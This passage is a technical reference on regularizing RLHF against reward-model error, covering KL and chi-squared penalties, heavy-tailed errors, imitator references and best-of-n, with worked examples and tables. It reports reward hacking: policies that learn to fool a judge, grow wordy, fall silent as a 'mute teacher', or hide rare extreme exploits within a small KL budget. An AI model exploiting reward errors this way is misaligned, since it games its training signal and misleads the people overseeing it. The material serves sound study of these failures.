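Their explanation is that resets guide training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate. They assume that similar responses have similar true rewards, so if the proxy reward differs greatly between two nearly identical responses, at least part of the difference must be error. For example, if the true rewards of two responses differ by at most 0.5, people should prefer the better one no more than 62% of the time. A reward model that scores them 3 apart predicts 95%. If a policy often produces such pairs, the reward model is often wrong on its responses.

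The training program cannot measure the reward model's errors, but it can measure the size of the gradient, which is how sharply the expected proxy reward changes with small changes to the policy's parameters. In the runs with resets, the gradient spiked at the start of each stage while the reward rose quickly, then shrank after the reward had levelled off. The reward model's errors on the policy's current outputs shrank with it. Each new stage therefore started from a policy whose outputs the reward model scored more accurately. This also explains why longer stages worked better, though they took more computation.

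### Penalizing the gradient directly

Ackermann and colleagues then dropped the KL penalty and penalized the squared size of the gradient instead. This method, which they call gradient regularization, does not refer to the initial policy. For each update, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference to steer towards flatter regions.

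The comparison used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the results. The figures are Qwen 2.5 models' win rates against the dataset's responses.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Early stopping only | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
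| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

All the trained models used early stopping, so the second and third rows are directly relevant to Gao and colleagues' result. Here, adding a KL penalty achieved more than early stopping alone. The rows compare policies at the points where the runs stopped rather than at equal divergence, but the difference suggests that the equivalence depends on the training set-up. The advantage of resets also depends on the set-up, since on this dataset resets did slightly worse than an ordinary penalty at the two larger sizes.

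Gradient regularization had a larger advantage when a small language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy initially answered 37.5% of the problems correctly. Without regularization, it learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either method for these problems, so a better-chosen β might narrow the gap.

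The method protects only against errors that form sharp peaks. A reward model that scores responses slightly higher for each additional sentence has no such peak, so a policy could grow steadily wordier without any sign of it in the gradient. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour flat regions where the reward is wrong, though they did not see this happen. Their proofs also assume that responses vary continuously, but text is discrete.

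### Balancing the initial and current policies

PPO with a KL penalty restrains the policy twice, by penalizing distance from the initial policy and by clipping each update. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that this becomes too restrictive once the current policy has moved away from the initial one, because the next policy has to stay close to both. They replace the two restraints with a single weighted penalty,

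β × [ α × KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) × KL(π ‖ πₜ) ],

where πₜ is the current policy and α is a weight between 0 and 1. They prove that this is equivalent to an ordinary KL penalty toward a blend of the two policies, proportional to π₀^α × πₜ^(1−α). As training improves the current policy, the blend improves too and gives more probability to good responses.

If each update were exact and the rewards kept the same scale, repeated updates would converge to the solution of an ordinary KL penalty with strength α × β. Setting both the current and the next policy to π in the update formula gives π ∝ π₀^α × π^(1−α) × exp(r/β), which simplifies to π ∝ π₀ × exp(r/(αβ)). At α = 0.1, the effective penalty toward the initial policy is therefore a tenth of β. The method is an ordinary KL penalty when α = 1. At α = 0, the reference resets to the current policy at every update, so the total distance from the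 initial policy has no limit.

In an experiment on helpful dialogue, adding the second KL penalty to PPO raised its win rate against the initial model from 80.9% to 88.4%, or to 90.4% with clipping as well. He and colleagues also report that a new algorithm built on the same penalty gets more reward for a given amount of divergence. However, they measure that algorithm's divergence as a weighted mix of the two divergences, which is normally smaller than the divergence from the initial policy. The result therefore does not show that the algorithm gets more reward at the same divergence from the initial policy.

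They also varied α while holding β at 0.05. As α fell, performance improved and responses became longer. At α = 0, which left only the pull toward the current policy, the model began to exploit the reward. Its responses became needlessly long, and 8% lacked an end-of-response marker.

Ackermann and colleagues' resets also removed the pull toward the initial policy, yet they raised true reward. One difference is that their reference moved less often. A run of 1,500 steps with a reset every 200 has only about seven resets, so by the formula β/k the effective strength of the pull falls to roughly an eighth of its starting value. When the reference moves at every update, the pull fades much sooner.

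## Which reward errors can a KL penalty guard against?

A KL penalty can limit the damage from a wrong reward when large errors are extremely rare under the reference policy. This protection fails when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. The protection is also weaker than it appears when the reference policy is only an imitation of the behaviour the developer trusts.

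### A limit on the expected error

Let e(y) be the reward error of response y, and let A be the average of exp(e/β) over responses from the reference policy. Then every policy π satisfies

expected error under π ≤ β × KL(π ‖ π₀) + β × ln A.

The proof uses the same step as the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective. Multiplying each reference probability by exp(e/β) and dividing by A gives a new policy. The KL divergence of π from this policy is KL(π ‖ π₀) − (expected error under π)/β + ln A. Since this divergence is never negative, rearranging gives the inequality.

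True reward is proxy reward minus error, so the inequality also puts a floor under the true reward:

expected true reward ≥ (expected proxy reward − β × KL) − β × ln A.

Training maximizes the part in brackets, so it raises the floor. The unknown errors affect the floor only through A, which is the same for every policy.

In the three-response example at β = 1, A is 0.99 + 0.01 × exp(3), or 1.19, and its logarithm is 0.17. The trained policy's divergence is 0.33 nats, so its expected error is at most 0.51, and the actual error is 0.45. The lower bound on the true reward is 0.12, and the actual value is 0.18. At β = 0.25, the term β × ln A grows to 1.85, which is about equal to the value of the objective, so the lower bound drops to about zero.

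The limit is simpler when the error averages zero under the reference policy and its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. In that case ln A is at most σ²/(2β²), so the expected error is at most β × KL + σ²/(2β). This holds for every β, and the value that makes it smallest, β = σ/√(2 × KL), gives

expected error ≤ σ × √(2 × KL).

With σ = 0.5 and a divergence of 8 nats, the expected error is at most 2 points. A policy that has gained 3 points of proxy reward at that divergence must have gained at least 1 point of true reward.

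*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same limit on the gain in any reward with Gaussian-like tails, for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. The limit grows with the square root of KL because of how rewards are distributed under the reference policy, so a better training algorithm cannot raise it.

A policy reaches the maximum error possible at a given KL divergence from the reference policy only if it optimizes the error alone. If true reward and error are independent Gaussians with equal variance, a policy trained on their sum reaches about 71% of that maximum.

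The σ in this formula can be much larger than the error's ordinary standard deviation, because it must also account for rare, extreme errors. In the three-response example, the error's standard deviation is 0.30. Always giving the garbled summary requires a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and raises the expected error by 2.97, so σ must be at least 0.98. A trainer who used the standard deviation of errors on ordinary samples as σ would understate the possible error by a factor of three.

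### The penalty as protection against an adversary

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) interprets regularization as a game in which the trainer picks a policy and an imaginary adversary then alters the rewards to hurt that policy. With a KL penalty, the adversary may subtract any amount Δ(y), positive or negative, from the reward of each response y, as long as the average of exp(Δ/β) under the reference policy is at most 1.

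A policy's lowest expected reward under the adversary is its proxy reward minus β × KL. By the inequality above, no permitted alteration lowers the reward by more than β × KL, and the alteration Δ = β × ln(π/π₀) lowers it by exactly that much. KL regularization maximizes this worst-case value, so the resulting policy has the highest worst-case expected reward.

At β = 1 in the example, the adversary does best by setting all three rewards to 0.30, which lowers the garbled summary's from 3 and the good summary's from 1 and raises the bland summary's from 0. Because the rewards are now equal, no other policy would do better against them. The value of the regularized objective is also 0.30.

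The largest cut the adversary can make to a single response is β × ln(1/π₀(y)). At β = 1, this is 4.6 points for the garbled summary but only 0.1 for the bland one. The penalty thus protects against larger overestimates of rare responses than of common ones. If the reward model greatly overrates a response the reference policy usually gives, the reference policy is worse than it appears, and staying close to it does not help. These limits shrink in proportion to β, and Brekelmans and colleagues likewise find that weaker regularization protects against a smaller set of altered rewards.

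The adversary also has to balance its cuts with increases elsewhere. An error that averages zero under the reference policy breaks this rule, because A, the average of exp(e/β), then exceeds 1. In the example it is 1.19. This does little harm as long as A is finite. Allowing the adversary an extra cut of β × ln A on every response lowers the guarantee by that amount but leaves the best policy unchanged, since adding a constant to all rewards never affects the policy. The penalty fails completely against heavy-tailed errors, for which A is infinite at every β.

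### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have a very high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from it. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the reference. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

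The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t and a desired gain c. Raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, and scale down all the others to make room. The responses above the threshold score at least t each, so they contribute at least c to the average. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) × ln(1/p),

where p is the probability that the reference policy scores above t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

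The next table gives the KL divergence needed to gain about 10 points or more when the reference policy's scores have a power-law or an exponential tail. The probability of a score above t is 1/t³ in the power-law case and exp(−t) in the exponential case.

| Threshold t | New probability of scoring above t | KL, power-law tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
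| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the power-law tail, a policy can gain 10 points with arbitrarily little KL divergence by aiming for rarer and more extreme scores. The KL-regularized objective then has no maximum, however large β is. The exponential tail is the borderline case. Each point gained adds about one nat of KL divergence, so the penalty outweighs the gain when β is above 1, but the objective can grow without limit when β is below 1.

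The average true reward barely changes in the power-law case, because the limit from the start of this section also applies to it. If the true reward has Gaussian-like tails with σ = 1, a divergence of 0.0003 nats can change its average by at most about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues extend the argument to language models, where a response's score depends only on the finished text, so any distribution over responses corresponds to some policy.

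Such a policy nearly always behaves like the reference but very occasionally gives a response with an extreme score. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, Kwa and Thomas's 2024 forum version of the work, a reader objected that the policy could learn this only by sampling some of those responses during training, where their scores would stand out. The author agreed and revised the post to say that detection could be "difficult" rather than "impossible". The remaining worry was about future training methods that people cannot inspect as easily.

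The theorem proves that these policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them. With a fixed β, they think it more likely that proxy reward and divergence both grow very large, in which case true reward might grow too. They are more pessimistic about a controller that holds the divergence at a target. Suppose that a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward and how extreme each exploit is. Once the exploits dominate the average score, reducing quality lowers proxy reward very little, while exploiting less often lowers it a lot. If divergence has to be reduced, training will therefore reduce quality.

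Bounding the reward rules out the catastrophe, because no score can be extreme enough to cause it. But it creates another problem when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that, if trained on clipped rewards, would treat a ruinous loss the same as a large one.

Another remedy, suggested in the forum version, is to cap the factor by which training can raise any response's probability. Best-of-n sampling already has such a cap, because it makes each response at most n times as likely as under the reference policy. Its expected error therefore cannot exceed n times the reference policy's average overestimate, but this does not guarantee any improvement. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if a policy accepts only responses scoring above a threshold, and the error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the policy's true reward returns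 to the reference level as the threshold rises.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* by studying how optimization changes the correlation between a goal and its measure. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which too much optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure determines which form applies. In these terms, the catastrophe that Kwa and colleagues describe is the weak form.

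### Light-tailed errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the true reward of the KL-regularized policy grows without limit as β falls to zero, if true reward and error are independent and light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit.

The exact solution to the KL-penalized problem multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and then normalizes. Since the proxy reward r is true reward plus error, the multiplier splits into one factor for each. If true reward and error are independent under the reference policy, the error's factor cancels out of the distribution of true reward, which shifts exactly as it would if the trainer had used the true reward with the same β. The error increases the divergence from the reference policy but does not lower the expected true reward. This reasoning requires the average of exp(error/β) under the reference policy to be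 finite. It is finite at every β for Gaussian errors, but for errors with exponential tails it becomes infinite below a certain β.

The Gaussian calculation earlier in this reference gave the same result, which conflicts with the experiments in which gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think the conflict arises because error and true reward are not independent in practice. Responses with large errors may tend to have features that people dislike. Kwa and colleagues also mention other possibilities, including that OpenAI's reward models have heavier-tailed errors than the open models they tested.

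It is also not enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true reward is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is zero for responses whose true reward is below −1 or above 1. For responses in between, the error is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these middle responses, because a true reward of 6 is far rarer than an error of 5 or 6. The true reward approaches a limit of 1, rather than the 0 that Kwa and colleagues give, because the better middle responses need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score. With either limit, the true reward stops rising however hard the trainer optimizes. As β falls, optimizing with a KL penalty leads to the same limit.

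### Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately Gaussian for the Pythia model on random text and for Starling on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

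A direct search for token sequences that Starling would score highly supplemented the sampling, which rarely reaches the extreme tail. The best sequences it found scored only a few points above ordinary text and were extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain about 0.026 points. Selecting Llama's higher-scoring responses would gain far more at the same divergence.

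This is reassuring evidence about two fairly small models from 2023. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a stronger search might find something worse. The tests also measured the tail of the proxy reward, not of the error. In principle, heavy tails in the error and the true reward could cancel out, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also write, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test the effect of a heavy tail, they took a small reward model's scores and raised the absolute value of each to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping its sign. This leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but makes extreme scores much more extreme. They then trained a Qwen model with 1.5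 billion parameters on the transformed scores and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard.

Under a KL penalty with the altered scores, proxy reward kept rising as divergence increased, while gold reward rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties, which like the chi-squared penalty penalize large increases in a response's probability much more than KL does, gold reward rose and levelled off. Zhang and colleagues used β = 1 throughout, and a Rényi penalty of the orders they tested is never smaller than the KL penalty on the same policy, so part of the improvement may come from constraining the policy more strongly. They also found that training a policy to exploit a reward model's weaknesses can produce heavy-tailed scores without artificial alteration.

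Estimates of tail shape can easily mislead. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) examines the tail index of toxicity scores. The index is zero for exponentially thin tails and positive for heavier ones. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Four models also appeared to have very heavy tails, with indices of 0.9 to 1.2, but the indices were close to zero once Zhou converted the scores from probabilities to log-odds. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models' indices takes at least 1,570 scores beyond the tail threshold for each model, or about 31,000 prompts per model if the threshold marks the top 5%. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a full model of the tail or check whether their estimates were stable.

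The toxicity results and the experiment with powers depend on the scale of the scores, so a trainer should measure the tail on the scale used in training, after any clipping or rescaling.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the reward tail separately for each prompt and use it to decide how aggressively to select among sampled responses. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they call a tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum. Their advice to be cautious with heavy tails therefore addresses a different problem from the rare, enormous errors that make A infinite.

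### When the reference is a learned imitator

A policy with finite KL divergence from the reference never does anything to which the reference gives zero probability. This guarantee is valuable if the reference is a trusted person or a thoroughly tested program. It rules out little if the reference is a language model, because a language model gives almost every response some probability, including many that no person in its training data would write.

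Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty toward a model trained to imitate a trusted person is unreliable for very capable systems. Suppose the person never takes some harmful action, the imitator takes it with probability 0.001, and the new policy matches the imitator exactly. The new policy's divergence from the imitator is then zero, and the person's divergence from the imitator, which imitation training minimizes, is about 0.001 nats. Although both are small, the new policy's divergence from the person is infinite, so keeping the policy close to an accurate imitator does not guarantee that it is close to the person.

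Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the person's behaviour so far, and gives more weight to shorter programs. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that fits the person's behaviour, and an event that has not yet happened. Write a modified program that acts identically until the event and maximizes the reward afterwards.
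2. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the modified program is only slightly longer. Each extra bit halves its initial weight.
3. The past behaviour cannot distinguish the two programs, because the event has never happened. The imitator must therefore keep giving the modified program some weight.
4. A policy trained to maximize the reward can wait for the event and then follow the modified program. Its total divergence is at most the number of extra bits times ln 2.

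If the modification took 100 bits, the KL divergence would be at most 69 nats over the rest of the system's life, however long, and however safely the person had always behaved. More training data helps only by making simple events that have never happened harder to find. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

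Another experiment tested for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model from 2023. The trained policy played a teacher in a conversation, and the original model played the student and served as the reference. The reward was a small sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. Instead of a KL penalty, the policy had a strict limit of 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence from the reference over the whole 256-token conversation.

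With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once both sides had fallen silent, the original model also predicted more silence, so most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty replies and later ones added almost none. With 10 nats, the policy did the same less consistently. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model's teacher over the 20-nat policy's 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat policy's 84.7% of the time.

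Lengthening the conversation without changing the total KL budget did not make empty replies less frequent, and with a budget of 20 nats it made them more frequent. A low average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a policy resembles its reference, because the policy can diverge once to change direction and then follow the reference's predictions.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic and that the experiment tests only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, but the experiment does not confirm that reward-maximizing behaviour is simple in general, which the theorem requires. They also did only seven training runs and discarded one because it had learned too little.

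Two further replies concern ordinary RLHF. The first is that the theorem's KL budget covers an entire lifetime, while a chatbot usually starts each conversation afresh, and a few nats per response may be too few to allow a complicated plan. The mute teacher example suggests that they can still allow a simple bad habit. The second is that a developer may trust the reference model because of its own test results, regardless of how well it imitates people. The KL divergence then does measure distance from what the developer trusts. But tests mostly reveal common behaviour, and the policy in the theorem uses behaviour that is too rare in the reference model for tests to find.

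Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the reference. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator requests help from a person. These requests become rarer over time. If the set includes a correct model of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so a KL budget relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models might be a start, but hesitate to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all its members might miss the same possibility.

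## How strong should regularization be if the size of the error is known?

A trainer who knows how far the proxy reward departs from the true reward can calculate how strong the regularization should be. Researchers have worked out rules for trainers who know the correlation between the two rewards, the mean squared error, or the largest possible angle between the two rewards. The rules based on correlation and squared error penalize chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence, and the rule based on the angle determines when to stop training.

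### Chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence of a policy π from the reference π₀ is

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1.

Chi-squared divergence is the factor by which training has multiplied a response's probability, averaged over the trained policy's responses, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same factor, so it grows much more slowly when a rare response becomes common. In the three-response example, both divergences are about 0.1 for a policy that always gives the bland summary. For a policy that always gives the garbled summary, KL divergence is 4.6 and chi-squared divergence is 99.

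Chi-squared divergence is useful because it limits how much reward error a policy can pick up. Compared with its average under the reference, the expected error can rise by at most

(standard deviation of the error) × √χ².

This limit follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product. It uses the error's ordinary standard deviation over responses from the reference policy, whereas the KL limit needed a larger figure to allow for rare, extreme errors. The error only has to have a finite variance, so the limit also covers many heavy-tailed errors against which a KL penalty fails. One policy in the earlier power-law example gained 10 points with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million.

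### A known correlation

A proxy reward usually looks reasonable because it correlates with the true reward in ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for instance, high average speed usually means short journey times. But a policy trained to maximize average speed learned to park a car on a motorway slip road, which sped up traffic on the motorway and left the cars on the slip road waiting indefinitely.

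Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this example to motivate a rule based on r, the correlation between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's behaviour. They prove that if r is positive, any policy satisfies

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ² ].

Each gain is the improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. Maximizing this lower bound means maximizing

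expected proxy reward − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The weight on the penalty is therefore σ√(1 − r²), which is zero for a perfect proxy and approaches σ for a nearly useless one.

To prove this, we express both rewards in standard deviations from their reference averages and subtract r times the true reward from the proxy reward. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the reference. The limit on error above implies that moving to a new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². Subtracting that amount from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the result.

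Suppose r is 0.8, so the weight is 0.6σ. Suppose also that training multiplies each response's probability by 1 + c·z, where z is the response's proxy reward in standard deviations above the average, and c is small enough that no probability becomes negative. Then √χ² equals c, and the proxy reward rises by c standard deviations. The guaranteed gain in true reward is (c − 0.6c)/0.8, or 0.5c. The actual gain is the correlation times c, or 0.8c. The guarantee is lower because it allows for a policy that moves entirely in the direction of the leftover error, while a policy that follows the proxy reward moves only partly in that direction.

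No policy with the same chi-squared divergence has a guarantee above 0.5c at this correlation. The highest possible guarantee is 0.27c at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.72c at 0.95.

In the three-response example, the correlation is 0.68 and σ is 0.41, so the weight is 0.30. The best policy under this penalty gives the good summary 67% of the time and the garbled one 33%, and never gives the bland one. The theorem guarantees a true reward of at least 0.49, and it is actually 0.67. The highest true reward that any KL penalty achieves in this example is 0.19.

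The rule also applies to the two variants of the example that a trainer could not tell apart from the original. If the garbled summary is brilliant, the correlation is 1 and the regularization weight is zero, so the policy can maximize the proxy. If the summary is harmful, the correlation is slightly negative, so the theorem gives no reason to move away from the reference.

The rule protects against harm, but it can miss an available improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which some policy would improve both rewards but no policy has a lower bound above zero, so maximizing the bound gains nothing over the reference policy.

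### Counting states as well as actions

In many tasks, each action affects the situations, or states, that come later. A KL penalty usually compares the two policies' choices in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there, a quantity called the occupancy measure.

A simulated patient with type 1 diabetes illustrates the difference between penalizing changes in a policy's choices and penalizing changes in the states it leads to. The policy administers insulin, and the proxy reward gives too much weight to insulin's cost. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time makes almost the same choices as the reference policy, but over many doses the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The penalty on choices therefore stays small, while the penalty on states increases as the glucose drifts.

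They also prove that no scaling of a penalty on differences in choices can guarantee an improvement in general. The proof uses a state that the reference policy leaves with a small probability at each step. Suppose that probability is 1%, a new policy raises it to 2%, and future rewards are discounted by 1% per step. The KL divergence between the two policies' choices in that state is only 0.004 nats, but the discounted time spent there falls by a third. If leaving raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, the penalty will be too small to prevent this change.

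The distinction disappears for a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, because its response does not affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the distinction to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

Nobody can directly calculate how often a policy visits each state in a large task. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the current policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Its output gives an estimate of how often the current policy visits a state relative to the reference policy, and the training program uses this ratio to calculate the penalty.

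The experiments covered five tasks, including traffic and glucose control. In the third, the model chose lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, and the proxy ignored political costs. In the fourth, it watered tomatoes in a small grid world, where a sprinkler made every plant look watered. The fifth was RLHF, in which a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained against a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

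| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions only | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions only | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

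In the glucose task, including states in the penalty mattered more than replacing KL with chi-squared, and penalties on actions alone did not improve on the reference. Replacing KL with chi-squared mattered most in the tomato task. In the pandemic task, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on states alone. Chi-squared was also more consistent in RLHF. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the win rate against the reference was between 52% and 54% in all five chi-squared runs, but ranged from 12% to 54% under KL.

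These experiments support the form of the penalty more than the formula for its weight. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of weights for each method and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a trainer without access to the true reward could not do. In the traffic, glucose and tomato tasks, the best weight for the chi-squared penalty on states and actions was 0.2σ, which the formula gives for a correlation of about 0.98.

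### A known mean squared error

The rule in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) depends on ε², the average squared reward error over the reference policy's responses to a prompt, and on coverage, C, which describes how much of a good policy's behaviour the reference already produces. C is the good policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference, plus 1. If the good policy always gives a response that the reference gives 9% of the time, C is 1/0.09, or about 11.

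Huang and colleagues prove that, when C is at least 16, every selection method has some case consistent with ε and C in which its true reward is at least ε√C/4 below the good policy's.

They then study best-of-n sampling, where n has two opposing effects. Drawing more responses makes it likelier that a good one is among them, which reduces the shortfall roughly in proportion to C/n. But best-of-n can make any response up to n times as likely as before, so the average squared error of the selected response can be as large as n × ε². This allows the proxy to overrate the selection by up to ε√n on average. Apart from a logarithmic factor and the range of the rewards, the best n is proportional to

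(C/ε)^(2/3).

A reward model with a tenth of the error therefore justifies about five times as many draws. The best n is finite for any fixed error. In the three-response example, true reward peaks at 0.71 around n = 25 and falls to 0.37 by n = 100.

Even with the best n, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot do better in the worst case. Reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 reduces the guaranteed shortfall by a factor of only about 100.

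A chi-squared penalty does better. Here β is the price on half the chi-squared divergence, so the policy maximizes expected proxy reward − β × χ²/2. The exact solution is

π(y) = π₀(y) × max( 0, (proxy reward − m) / β ),

where m is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Where the KL solution has an exponential function of the reward, this formula has a straight line, and it drops every response that scores below m.

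Three quantities limit how far this policy's true reward can fall short of the good policy's:

- The proxy may underrate the good policy, by at most ε√C.
- The good policy would pay a penalty of about βC/2 for its distance from the reference, and the trained policy may be a worse one that avoids this cost.
- The proxy may overrate the trained policy. If the trained policy's own chi-squared divergence plus 1 is C′, errors can add at most ε√C′ to its score, but the penalty takes away βC′/2. The difference is largest when √C′ = ε/β, where it is ε²/(2β).

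The shortfall is therefore at most ε√C + βC/2 + ε²/(2β). Huang and colleagues prove a limit of the same form, up to constant factors. A high β makes the term in βC large because the policy stays too close to the reference. A low β makes the term in ε²/β large because the policy exploits errors. The two balance at

β = ε/√C,

and the total is then 2ε√C, which matches the limit for all methods apart from the constant. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) reaches a similar result for training on preference data, with the same two opposed terms and a β of 2ε/√C.

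### Misjudging the error by a factor of two

The balance between the two terms is fairly forgiving. If a trainer overestimates ε by a factor of k, β is k times too high. The term in βC becomes k times as large, and the term in ε²/β shrinks to 1/k of its value. Since the two were equal at the best β, their sum changes by a factor of

(k + 1/k) / 2.

For k = 2 this is 1.25, so the sum rises by only 25%. Underestimating ε by half has the same effect. A tenfold mistake in either direction makes the sum about five times as large. Misjudging the coverage C matters less because β depends on its square root, so a fourfold mistake in C has the same effect on β as a twofold mistake in ε.

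The next table applies the rule to the three-response example. The mean squared error is 0.09, so ε is 0.3. If the good policy always gives the good summary, √C is 3.33, and the rule gives a β of 0.09.

| Trainer's estimate of ε | β | Bland | Good | Garbled | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 2 times too high | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
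| Correct | 0.09 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Half the true value | 0.045 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A tenth of the true value | 0.009 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Overestimating or underestimating the error by a factor of two loses about a quarter of the true reward. Tenfold mistakes have unequal effects, although the formula treats them alike. Overestimating the error tenfold still doubles the reference policy's true reward of 0.09, while underestimating it tenfold loses all of the true reward. The formula gives an upper limit on the shortfall, not a prediction. Here that limit is 2, which guarantees nothing when the good policy's true reward is only 1.

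### Why a KL penalty can miss the guarantee

Huang and colleagues note that a KL penalty can fail to match the chi-squared guarantee whatever its strength, a result they credit to *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. To see how, suppose the reference policy in the three-response example gives the garbled summary only once in a million responses and the bland one correspondingly more often. The error ε falls from 0.3 to 0.003, and the chi-squared rule now guarantees a true reward within 0.02 of the good policy's. The policy this rule prescribes gives the good summary 99.8% of the time.

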